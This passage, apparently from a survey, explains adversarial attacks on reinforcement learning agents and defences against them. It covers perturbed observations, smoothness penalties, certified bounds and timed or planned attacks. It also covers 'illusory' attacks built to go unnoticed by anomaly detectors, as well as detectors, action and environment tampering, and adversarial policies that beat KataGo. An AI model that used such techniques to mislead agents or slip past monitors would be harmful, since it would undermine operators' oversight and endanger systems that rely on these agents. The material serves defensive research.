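The attackers changed the 130 numbers in software, after the encoder had processed the camera's images. The test therefore shows what an intruder inside the robot's perception system could do, but not whether someone could produce the same changes by shining a light at the camera or altering the track. It also involved only one robot on one track, with runs spread over four sessions.

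### Altered answers in a medical questionnaire

Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, attacked an agent whose observations are a person's answers to health questions. The agent decides which question to ask next and when to stop and predict whether the person is at high risk of dying within four years. Liu worked with records from a US health survey, not with patients or clinicians.

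Liu compared six attack methods in which the attacker had full access to the model and altered the answers of 1,000 people whom the agent had classified correctly. On average, the methods reversed between 33% and 65% of the predictions. These averages cover changes of 0.1 to 2.0 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a change of 2.0 can turn any answer into its opposite. The danger from subtle tampering is better measured at 0.1, or 5% of the scale, where the methods reversed between 18% and 37% of the predictions.

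In this setting, an attack has to produce believable answers, so Liu wrote 247 rules for checking them. One rule rejects a pregnant patient recorded as male. After automatic corrections, the answers satisfied every rule for 40 of the 42 combinations of attack method and size of change. But answers that satisfy every rule can still be plainly false. Liu notes that the largest changes could turn a 20-year-old into a 60-year-old, which a clinician in the room would notice but which might go unnoticed on an online form.

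### Smoothness penalties

Zhang and colleagues found that simple adversarial training, which attacks the agent in half of its training steps so that it learns to cope, often made agents worse. They proposed adding a smoothness penalty during training instead. The algorithm looks for the permitted false reading that would change the agent's action most, and penalises the network for the size of that change. In the linear example, such a penalty might halve the weight differences to 0.05. The attacker could then reduce the lead of 0.15 by only 0.1, and the agent would still turn left.

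Their theory gives a reason to train for smoothness. An adversary can reduce the agent's total discounted reward by at most a constant times the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities for a true reading and for a permitted false one. But the constant is so large that this bound rarely amounts to a guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is about 19,800, while the agent can lose at most 100, so the bound is useful only if false readings shift the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point.

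The table gives average scores without an attack and under the strongest attack tried. The first three rows are Atari games, where the attack changes each pixel by up to 1/255. The others are simulated walking robots trained with PPO, a common algorithm that trains a policy directly. For these, the attack changes each normalised reading by up to 0.05 or 0.075.

| Task | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Smoothness penalty |
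|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 → −21 | 10 → −21 | 21 → 21 |
| Freeway | 34 → 0 | 25 → 0 | 30 → 30 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 → 56 | 1,126 → 9 | 1,235 → 1,232 |
| Hopper | 3,168 → 733 | 174 → 42 | 3,523 → 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 → 914 | −11 → −12 | 4,912 → 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 → 884 | 234 → 98 | 6,624 → 6,074 |

In Pong, −21 is the worst possible score. With the penalty, agents that were not under attack performed slightly worse in Freeway and BankHeist and better on the walking robots. But under attack, Hopper still lost 60% of its score and Walker2d lost half.

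In the Atari games, one version of the method can also prove that no permitted change would alter the agent's action at a given step. It does this by computing bounds on the network's output that hold for every permitted observation. The proof succeeded for every step in Pong and Freeway, 98% of steps in BankHeist and 48% in RoadRunner. The attacker cannot change a game's score if the proof covers every step, but the method gives no practical guarantee about the score if the proof fails at even one.

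Fan and colleagues later tested their attack based on recordings against controllers with smoothness penalties. On a simulated car task, the best of three penalties cut the average number of violations from 97 to under 1, while the weakest reduced it to 56. The added safety lowered performance on one of the drone tasks, where normal return fell from 1,137 to 553, and one penalty left the drone with almost no return.

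Training cars to drive more slowly, a simpler defence, also worked well. These cars had no violations at small and medium budgets, but lost 7% to 15% of their normal return. At the largest budget they still had violations, but far less often than the faster car.

### Training against a learned adversary

A defence tested only against known attacks may fail against a better one. An older attack barely lowered the ordinary Walker2d agent's score, from 4,620 to 4,589. Zhang and colleagues designed a stronger attack that cut the same agent's score to 914. A developer who had tried only the older attack would have thought the agent safe.

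In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained the adversary as well as the agent. Finding the worst adversary is a reinforcement learning problem, so they used reinforcement learning to train one, and it was much stronger than earlier attacks. They then alternated between training the agent and training the adversary, so that each adapted to the other. On several simulated control tasks, the resulting agents held up better under strong attacks than those from earlier methods. Agents with a memory of past readings could be more robust still, which fits the finding that there may be no best policy among those that use only the current reading.

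The method doesn't provide a guarantee. In theory the optimal adversary finds the worst case, but a trained adversary only approximates the optimal one, and another attacker may find something it missed. The developer also has to train a second agent alongside the first.

Adversarial training against fixed attack methods can fail badly against a new one. Fan and colleagues tested three controllers for each task, two trained against existing attacks and one against random noise. On the car task, all three resisted random changes much better than an ordinary controller, but they averaged 65 to 72 violations under the new attack. On one drone task they did worse than the ordinary controller, with 108 to 259 violations compared with 66 for the ordinary controller.

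### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can do more than a stated amount of harm. Two methods from 2021 obtain such bounds by adding random noise to the agent's input, a technique called randomised smoothing. The noise blurs the difference between a true reading and a slightly altered one, so the agent's average behaviour can't change abruptly between them.

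Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify single actions by feeding the network many noisy copies of each reading and averaging the resulting Q-values. The agent takes the action with the highest average. No change with an ℓ2 size up to r can alter that choice, where

r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, q₁ and q₂ are the two highest averages rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.5, r is about 0.026. The attack in the linear example moves 100 inputs by 0.02 each, for an ℓ2 size of 0.2, so it would be far outside this guarantee.

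More noise increases the first factor, but it also blurs the reading and brings the two averages closer together. The right amount depends on the task. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, agents could tolerate a σ of up to 1. In Pong, the suitable range was about 0.01 to 0.03.

CROP also provides lower bounds on the total reward when the attacker can make a change of a given size at every step. The tightest bound comes from a search that lists the actions an attacker could provoke in each state, follows every resulting course of the game and takes the lowest total reward. The search needs the exact result of each action, so it works only in environments with no randomness, which excludes most real settings.

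Wu, Li and colleagues applied CROP to agents from nine training methods, and no method was best in every environment. RadialRL, which trains against a worst-case bound, had the strongest certificates in Freeway, and Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty had the strongest in Pong. For several agents, the certified score was close to the lowest score under a real attack, so those bounds were not far below the true worst case. But in Pong the search found a useful bound only for very small changes to the observations. Agents that performed equally well under attack sometimes had very different certificates, so a good test result alone is weak evidence about the worst case.

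Proofs for image classifiers assume that the attacker picks the change without knowing how the random noise will turn out. Against an agent, the attacker can watch how earlier noise affected its actions and adapt. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound that covers such an attacker. Their agent adds fresh noise to each observation, and the attacker has one ℓ2 budget B for the whole episode, to spend on whichever steps it likes. If the agent reaches a given score with probability p when nobody interferes, then under any such attack it reaches that score with a probability of at least

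Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ converts a position on the normal curve back into a probability. For an agent that normally succeeds 95% of the time, the guarantee is 74% when B equals σ and 36% when B is twice σ. Individual actions may change under attack, since the bound covers only the final result. Kumar and colleagues also constructed a case in which an attacker achieves exactly this much harm, so nobody can improve the formula without assuming more about the task or the agent.

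Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two video games and two simple control problems. The smoothed agent's guaranteed performance was higher than an undefended agent's measured performance under attack in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in a shortened version of Pong. The smoothed agents also performed much better than guaranteed under the attacks the researchers tried, but the researchers could not tell whether the guarantee was too low or their attacks were too weak.

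The shortened Pong ended after one point, or about 100 steps. Kumar and colleagues found that their guarantees do not scale to a full game. One difficulty is that the budget, B, covers the whole episode. An attacker who spreads it evenly over 100 steps can make changes of size B/10 at each step, but over 10,000 steps can make changes of only B/100. A guarantee for a robot that works all day would therefore cover only tiny changes to each reading. A later paper, *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), uses optimisation to find the lower bound on the average total reward directly.

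All of these guarantees depend on how they measure the size of a change. Altering each of an Atari agent's 28,224 inputs by 0.001 produces a change with an ℓ2 size of about 0.17, while drawing a white ball of 16 pixels on a black background produces one with a size of 4. A certificate with a limit of 0.2 would cover the first change but not the second. These measures do not apply directly to text, such as the web pages that a language-model agent reads, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

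## Attacks planned over many steps

An agent's actions change what happens next, so the effects of altered observations compound over time, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. By contrast, an image classifier's mistake about one picture doesn't affect the next. Even a hundred wrong actions may do an agent no harm at some moments, but a single one at another moment can put it in a situation it can't recover from. Attackers can therefore do more damage by choosing when to interfere and by planning several steps ahead.

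Suppose the warehouse robot is back at the junction where turning left has a Q-value of 0.9 and turning right has a Q-value of 0.66. It can now also go straight along the loading dock and deliver its box on the third step. With γ still at 0.9, that route has a Q-value of 0.81. An attacker who compares only these Q-values makes the robot turn right, which lowers its expected discounted return by 0.24.

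But the dock has an open edge. An attacker who plans ahead sends the robot straight on, which seems to lower its return by only 0.09, and then makes it drive off the edge on the next step. The reward of −3 for a rescue, discounted by one step, gives a return of −2.7. The dock's Q-value didn't reflect this danger because it measures the expected return if the robot follows its own policy afterwards, and under that policy the robot never drives off the edge.

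Some agents plan with a world model, a learned simulation of their surroundings. According to *WMAttack* (2026), a corrupted observation may also distort the futures such an agent simulates, which leads to further errors in its actions.

### Choosing the moment

An attacker who can interfere at any of 100 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of steps to choose from, far too many to test. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple rule instead. At each step, the attacker measures the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the attacker alters the image the agent sees to make it take its least preferred action.

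In Pong, the gap is large when the ball is close to the paddle and small when it is far away. In one game, altering the image when the gap was large made the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball, while altering it when the gap was small had no effect on the score.

Lin and colleagues tested the rule on five Atari games, changing each pixel by less than about 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the score as much as attacking every step.

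The rule requires white-box access to the policy. It also measures how strongly the agent prefers an action, not how much harm the wrong action would do. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pan and Cambria, 2022) replaces the threshold with a second agent that learns when to attack. The second agent earns reward for lowering the target's score, changing the target's actions and attacking rarely.

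In the reported Pong results, an unattacked agent scored about 18. Attacking 56% of the steps lowered the score to −9.4, while attacking only 4% lowered it to −11.4. The number of attacked steps is therefore a poor measure of the damage.

The timing an attacker learned in one game often failed to transfer to others. On a measure that combines damage with restraint, an attacker trained on Seaquest scored 0.81 in that game but 0.04 in Pong. The learned attacker beat the threshold rule on this measure, for example by 0.98 to 0.87 in Pong. But Li and colleagues designed the measure and trained their attacker to maximise it, so the comparison favours their method.

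### Steering an agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues also tried to lead agents to a particular state, which they call an enchanting attack. It works as follows.

1. A prediction model estimates which images would follow from different sequences of actions.
2. A planning algorithm looks for a sequence that ends close to the chosen state.
3. The attacker alters the current image so that the agent takes the first action in the sequence.
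4. The attacker observes the result and plans again from there, in case the agent did something else.

This attack alters every image the agent sees on the way to the target. When the target was less than 40 steps away, it succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the prediction model was less accurate.

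An attacker can train the prediction model on recorded games without any information about the agent, but still needs the policy's weights to alter the images. The targets were states that a random sequence of actions had reached from the same starting point. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can steer these agents to reachable states, but not how often a disastrous state would be reachable.

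### The attacker's own decision process

If an agent's policy is fixed, an attacker can treat the agent as part of the environment, so the attacker's task is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Earlier work on the state-adversarial model showed this for altered observations. McMahan and colleagues extended the result to attacks on the true state, the observation, the action and the reward, in any combination.

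In this model, the attacker has four moves in each of the agent's time steps, one for each signal it might replace. The attacker's state is a record of what has happened so far within the step. Its actions are the permitted replacements, including leaving the signal alone, and its reward arrives after the fourth move. Its discount factor is the fourth root of the agent's, so four moves discount future reward as much as one agent step. If the agent's factor γ is 0.9, the attacker's is about 0.974.

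McMahan and colleagues prove that the best policy in this process is also the best possible attack. If the numbers of states, observations, actions and rewards are finite, an attacker can find it in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof makes several assumptions about access:

- The agent's policy stays fixed.
- The attacker sees the true state, observation, action and reward as they occur.
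- To compute the attack in advance, the attacker must know both the environment and the policy in full.
- Without that knowledge, the attacker can learn the attack by trial and error, but needs many episodes against the same policy.

An attacker needs a complete view of the interaction and time to practise, but not the policy's weights. The operator might notice the attack during that practice. A running time polynomial in the number of states is little help to an attacker if the states are images, because the number of possible images is enormous.

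McMahan and colleagues illustrated the theory on a 10 × 10 grid with lava in some cells. The agent has 20 steps and loses 20 points each time it enters lava. Without an attack, its best policy earns 3 points. The attacker could interfere only in two unmonitored areas. The best attack on observations reduced the return to −100, the best attack on actions to −160, and the best attack on the true state to 0. Moving the agent directly into lava did less damage because the agent left straight away.

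### Searching for the worst attack on large networks

An attacker who alters an Atari agent's input must choose 28,224 numbers at every step, too many for a learned adversary to search efficiently. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) divides the task into two parts. If the agent always takes its preferred action, a learned "director" picks the action the attacker wants it to take, from at most 18 in Atari games. An "actor" then uses the weights of the agent's policy to find a permitted change to the image that pushes the agent towards that action.

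Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible director, combined with an exact actor, produces the most damaging attack within the given limit. They assume the agent's policy is fixed and that the attacker knows the policy's weights and can watch the agent's states, actions and rewards. The attacker doesn't have to know the rules of the environment. In practice, both the director and the actor are approximations, so the trained attack may do less damage than the worst case.

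The table compares average scores under this attack, the best attack that treats each step separately, and the learned adversary from the previous section. The Atari attacks change each pixel by at most 0.0002 to 0.001, and the attacks on simulated robots change each reading by at most 0.15.

| Task | No attack | Best step-by-step attack | Earlier learned adversary | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
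| Pong | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Boxing | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant (robot) | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The earlier adversary barely affected the Atari agents, because it learned too little in the same number of training steps. In HalfCheetah, it did more damage than the new attack, so the new attack had not found the worst case there.

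The new attack also defeated agents that had seemed robust. In Ant, an agent trained with a smoothness penalty earned 2,511 under the earlier learned adversary but −1,296 under the new attack. An agent trained in alternation with the earlier adversary fell from 3,765 to 220.

Sun and colleagues then trained agents against their own attack. Under that attack, an agent trained in Ant earned a reward of 2,986 and one trained in Hopper earned 2,521. But the Hopper agent earned only 1,529 under the earlier attack, so testing it only against the new one would have overstated its robustness.

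### Defence as a game

McMahan and colleagues propose choosing the policy with the best return against the attacker's best response, rather than training against particular attacks. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The defender needs to know what the attacker wants and which changes it can make, but not the attacker's method.

If the agent always knows its true state and the task has a fixed number of steps, the defender can work backwards from the last step. For each action available at that step, the defender works out the attacker's best response, then keeps the action that gives the agent the best result. The defender then repeats this for each earlier step. For attacks on the true state, actions and rewards, this takes polynomial time.

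The method fails if the attacker can alter observations. The agent must then choose a single action to cover every state that could have produced the observation, and the best choice may depend on everything it has seen so far. McMahan and colleagues prove that even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to compute, so no known algorithm can find one efficiently in every case.

On the lava grid, the defence produced a path between the two unmonitored areas, and the agent still earned 3 points. This worked because the defender knew where attacks could happen and an equally good path avoided those areas. McMahan and colleagues note that an attacker may be too powerful for any defence to help. They therefore call for better detection, which would limit what an attacker can do without raising an alarm.

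### Small changes that look impossible and large ones that look normal

A limit on the size of each change is a poor test of whether the whole sequence looks plausible. Suppose a robot moves forward 1 cm per step, and an attacker shifts its position readings by 2 cm, alternating between forward and backward. Each change is small, but the robot appears to jump back 3 cm and then forward 5 cm while its wheels turn steadily. If the attacker instead adds 10 metres to every reading from the start of the trip, the error is far larger, but the readings fit the robot's movements exactly.

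*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that, in an attack on a power-system agent, 97.6% of the differences between successive altered observations fell within the normal range. This check looked at the size of each reading's changes, and the paper notes that a machine-learning detector that considers all the readings together might still distinguish the attack from normal operation.

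### Illusory attacks

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) measures how detectable an attack is by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of observation and action sequences with and without the attack. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical, in which case no test based on those sequences can do better than guessing. The paper calls such an attack a perfect illusory attack.

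The simplest example has two starting states, A and B, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The agent sees which state it is in and picks an action, earning an average reward of 1. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the agent then sees A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, so the attack can be detected over many episodes. The attacker can avoid detection by always lying in state A and lying half of the time in state B. The agent then sees A one-third of the time, as it would without an attack, and its average reward falls to 1/6 rather than 0.

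In longer tasks, a perfect illusory attack shows the agent a false starting position and then simulates the results of the agent's actions, so the agent sees a consistent world that isn't the one it is acting in. The attacker needs an accurate model of the environment and enough control to replace the observations completely. The attack also requires that the agent have no independent source of information, such as a second sensor or a trustworthy reward.

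Franzmeyer and colleagues tested a less strict version, which allows a small divergence, on four simulated control tasks. The target used a detector from Haider and colleagues (2023), which learns how the environment normally behaves and gives each step an anomaly score. An added rule, tuned to give false alarms in 3% of normal episodes, raised an alarm when the scores had accumulated far enough above their usual level. The table compares the illusory attack with a learned attack that ignores detection, at the larger of two limits on the size of each change.

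| Task | Normal return | Return under ordinary attack | Detected | Return under illusory attack | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 9 | 100% | 11 | 4% |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −980 | 4% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | −241 | 0% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | 96% | −261 | 2% |

When the limit on the size of the changes was cut to a quarter, the detector still caught the ordinary attack in 76% to 100% of episodes. One attack of that size on CartPole lowered the return only from 500 to 485, but the detector flagged 87% of the episodes.

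The perfect version was no more detectable than normal operation, but its effect varied. It reduced the return to 30 in CartPole but only to 679 in Hopper. The less strict attacks had an advantage in these tests because the researchers had adjusted them to this detector's sensitivity, so another detector might catch more of them.

Ten graduate-level students also watched short videos of CartPole and Pendulum and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They said the system was different in 34% of the normal videos, 81% of the videos with the ordinary attack and 32% of the videos with the illusory attack.

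The difference between 34% and 32% was not statistically significant, but a study of ten people could easily miss a modest difference. The CartPole clips lasted only ten frames, and the participants were new to the task. An experienced operator who watches a machine for hours might do better.

### Detectors based on the next observation

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) presents an early detector that uses a model to predict the current image from earlier images and actions. The detector feeds both the predicted and the received image to the policy and compares the resulting action probabilities. If they differ by more than a threshold, it raises an alarm, and the agent can act on the predicted image instead.

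On five Atari games, this detector generally did better than three detectors that examine one image at a time. It could still recognise attacks that lasted 200 consecutive images, and agents that acted on the predicted images kept much of their score.

The paper reports accuracy as curves of precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) against recall (the share of attacks detected). The attacker struck at half of the steps in these tests, which makes high precision easier to achieve than it would be if attacks were rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 5% of normal images. About 95% of its alarms are genuine if half of the images are altered, but fewer than 2% are genuine if only one image in a thousand is altered.

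The detector also depends on accurate predictions. In Pong, it worked better as the prediction model improved, and the researchers expect difficulties in uncontrolled physical settings, where the next image is much harder to predict. They tested only attackers who were unaware of the detector. An attacker who knows about it might try to mislead the prediction model too. The researchers argue that this would require altering more images, which would make the attack easier to notice.

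Later detectors check for other kinds of consistency over time. Wu and colleagues describe one called AD3, which compares the agent's current action probabilities with a reference learned before deployment, and another that checks whether movement in the images is continuous.

### Detectors based on the agent's own estimates

An agent can also look for inconsistencies in its Q-values. On average, the Q-value of an action should equal the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. In *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Rani and Franceschetti (2026) use this to detect an attacker who replaces the agent's feedback with readings from an imperfect model of the system. Their detector averages the mismatch for each state-action pair and raises an alarm if the largest average is too high.

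They prove that the detector will eventually catch the attack without false alarms if

Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε

Here ε is an upper bound on the error in the agent's Q-values, and Φ is the smallest shift in expected return that the attacker's modelling errors cause for any state and action. With γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, Φ must be above 0.28. If the attacker interferes only 10% of the time, this threshold rises tenfold to 2.8.

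The agent therefore needs a more accurate model of the system than the attacker has. If the attacker's model is exact, Φ is 0 and there is no guarantee, just as no test can detect a perfect illusory attack.

The training time the agent needs is proportional to the attacker's learning time, multiplied by (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³. This factor is about 9 for γ = 0.4, the value in the experiment, but about 4 million for γ = 0.99. The experiment used a simulated random walk with 11 positions, so it provides little evidence about larger systems. The guarantee also applies only after the agent has received enough readings, and a well-timed attack may cause damage before then.

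### After an alarm

A detector helps only if the agent has a safe response to an alarm. Schott and colleagues note that an agent can skip a suspicious observation if it doesn't need to act on every one. A parked warehouse robot can wait for the next reading, but a drone in flight has to keep controlling its motors.

False alarms also disrupt work, particularly if each one stops the machine. A robot that makes 1,000 trips a day with a 3% false alarm rate per trip would stop unnecessarily about 30 times a day. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) accounts for false alarms in a game between an attacker who falsifies traffic data and a defender who decides at each step whether to raise an alarm. The defender loses points for every vehicle still on the road and a fixed number of points for each false alarm. A higher false alarm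 penalty gives the defender a reason to wait for stronger evidence, which gives the attacker more time.

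## Attacks through actions, surroundings, opponents and teammates

An agent can fail even when all its sensors work. In the warehouse, an attacker might send the robot's motors the wrong command, pour oil on the floor, drive a second robot erratically in front of the first, or make a teammate report that a blocked aisle is clear.

### Changed actions

To change an action, an attacker needs access to the path between the policy and the motors. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of malicious hardware in a motor unit and a flaw in the Bluetooth link that carries a robot's commands. Standen and colleagues explain that the new action can be harmful in itself and can also put the agent in a state where its policy performs poorly.

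Smoothness penalties make a policy less sensitive to false readings, so they don't help when the readings are accurate. An operator could compare each command with the robot's measured movement, but a slipping wheel would also cause a mismatch.

*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee et al., 2020) presents two white-box attacks on actions, tested on simulated control tasks. The myopic attack has a separate budget for each step and makes the change that looks most harmful at that moment. The look-ahead attack has one budget for several steps and uses a model of the agent's future movements to decide when to use it. With the same total budget, the look-ahead attack lowered the agents' rewards considerably more.

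Suppose an attacker can shift the warehouse robot's steering by a total of 10 degrees over ten steps along the loading dock. A myopic attacker shifts it by 1 degree at every step, and the robot keeps correcting its course. An attacker who looks ahead saves all 10 degrees for the moment when the robot is closest to the edge. The larger shift may be easier to detect, but the robot may go over the edge before anyone can stop it.

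An attacker can also remove some of the actions available to an agent. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies agents that learned small poker games and other tasks through self-play, in which an agent practises against itself. An adversary that chose which actions to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a poker game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. The agents didn't recover with further training. The number of actions left mattered less than whether the agent still had good choices at important points that the game often reached.

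### Altered surroundings

*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) describes a study by Tanev and colleagues of a robot that uses images to grasp objects. The attackers designed a patch, a small printable sticker with a conspicuous pattern, and adjusted the pattern over 100 grasping episodes to minimize the robot's total reward. With the patch in view, the robot could become unable to do its task.

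An attacker who controls the camera's output can compute a new change for every image. A physical patch, such as a sticker, stays the same throughout the episode, so one pattern has to work in many different images, but the attacker needs no access to the camera or the software. People would see the patch, but they might not recognise it as an attack.

Researchers have tried similar attacks on simulated cars. Boloor and colleagues painted black lines on a simulated road and made the car turn the wrong way. But nobody had tested any of the six driving attacks in the survey on a real vehicle. Demontis and colleagues also cite evidence that fooling a car's object detector isn't always enough, because later stages of processing can correct the error.

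Other changes affect what the agent's actions do. Xiao and colleagues suggest altering the surface of a road or the distribution of a robot's mass. A robot that learned to brake on dry concrete may stop too late on oil, even if it detects the obstacle correctly. Xiao and colleagues designed an attack that searches for physical conditions in which an agent fails in a particular way. The attack must query the policy but doesn't need its weights. Of the 12 attacks they compare, it is the only one they classify as physically feasible.

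### Disturbances that are too strong to learn from

Training an agent under disturbances can prepare it for them, but only if they have the right strength. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with the example of a narrow bridge. If another route is only slightly worse, disturbing the agent as it approaches the bridge can teach it to go around. But if the bridge is the only route and the disturbance makes it impossible to cross, every attempt fails, and the agent can't learn which actions are better, however long it trains. If the disturbance is too weak, the agent learns nothing new.

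The paper's solution is to limit how much of the achievable return an attack can destroy:

Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α [Q_normal(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)]

The three Q values are the returns of the best policies under the attack, under the worst permitted attack, and under no attack. The number α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1. If the best return from the bridge is 10 normally and 0 under the worst attack, an attack with α = 0.6 must still allow a return of at least 6.

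α also affects which route the agent learns to prefer. Roughly, a route's value becomes α times its normal return plus (1 − α) times its worst-case return. If a detour returns 8 normally and 4 under the worst attack, then at α = 0.6 the detour is worth 6.4 and the bridge 6, so the agent takes the detour. At α = 0.8, the detour is worth 7.2 and the bridge 8, so it crosses the bridge.

In a small grid world with disturbed movements, a standard worst-case method produced an agent so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. The new method, with α = 0.3, produced an agent that reached the goal. The paper's experiments with neural networks cover only altered observations, on a simulated running robot. Agents trained against attacks of a single strength did well mainly at that strength. Agents trained with α = 0.6 did better than those trained at random strengths, both with and without an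 attack. It is still unknown whether the method works as well for neural-network agents facing oily floors or shifted weights.

### Adversarial policies in simulated robot games

An attacker who controls another agent in the same environment can attack the target without access to its sensors or motors. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed that such an attacker can win by confusing the target rather than outplaying it.

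The researchers used four zero-sum games between two simulated robots, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The targets had learned through self-play over 680 to 1,360 million time steps. The researchers froze each target and trained an opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the target's own training. The opponent could observe the target's behaviour but not its weights.

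As in the attacks planned over many steps, the frozen target becomes part of the attacker's environment:

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν), with a_ν ~ π_ν(· | s)

T gives the probability of each next state, given both robots' actions. The attacker picks only its own action, a_α, while the target's action, a_ν, comes from the frozen policy π_ν.

In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact.

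The runner may have lost partly because it had never seen an opponent on the ground. Unfamiliar behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat it, though, since blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of these games. In a penalty shoot-out game, such opponents won 30% to 50% of the time, so the adversary's success there may be partly due to the target's general weakness.

The researchers then gave the runner a fixed, typical value for the blocker's position, so the runner could no longer see what the blocker was doing.

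| Runner | Ordinary blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against an ordinary blocker but became almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary was therefore winning by influencing what the runner saw, even though the runner's observations were accurate.

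The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where a player loses by falling over. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of its games while trying to tackle it, but against two other targets the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. The adversary did much worse when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues point out that a four-legged robot's position takes 15 numbers to describe, compared with 24 for a humanoid, which gives the adversary fewer inputs to manipulate. A four-legged robot may also be harder to topple.

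Retraining the runner against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a runner that trained only against the adversary could no longer deal with an ordinary blocker, and one that trained against both lost 57% of its games to the ordinary blocker, up from 48%. New adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the original had. They lay in the runner's path and tripped it, so the retraining may have fixed the runner's confusion without making it less clumsy.

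### Adversarial policies against KataGo

The robots in these games were below human level, so they might have failed because they lacked skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it.

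KataGo learned through self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The number of visits per move measures how much it searches. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. They trained an adversary as follows.

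1. The adversary starts with random weights and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. When the adversary searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.
4. Once it wins often enough, it faces a later version of KataGo or one that searches more.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. With this patch, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the adversary.

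Training another adversary against the patched program revealed a deeper weakness. This cyclic adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used for KataGo. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

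| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Cyclic adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Searching more helps, but a move takes over an hour at 10 million visits on high-end consumer hardware. The last win rate comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 84%.

A program that beats KataGo might just be better at Go. To test this, Wang and colleagues also had the adversary play human amateurs. It lost to them, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. A generally stronger player would have beaten the amateurs too. The researchers also tracked the computing power used for training, because anyone could beat KataGo by training a similar program for much longer.

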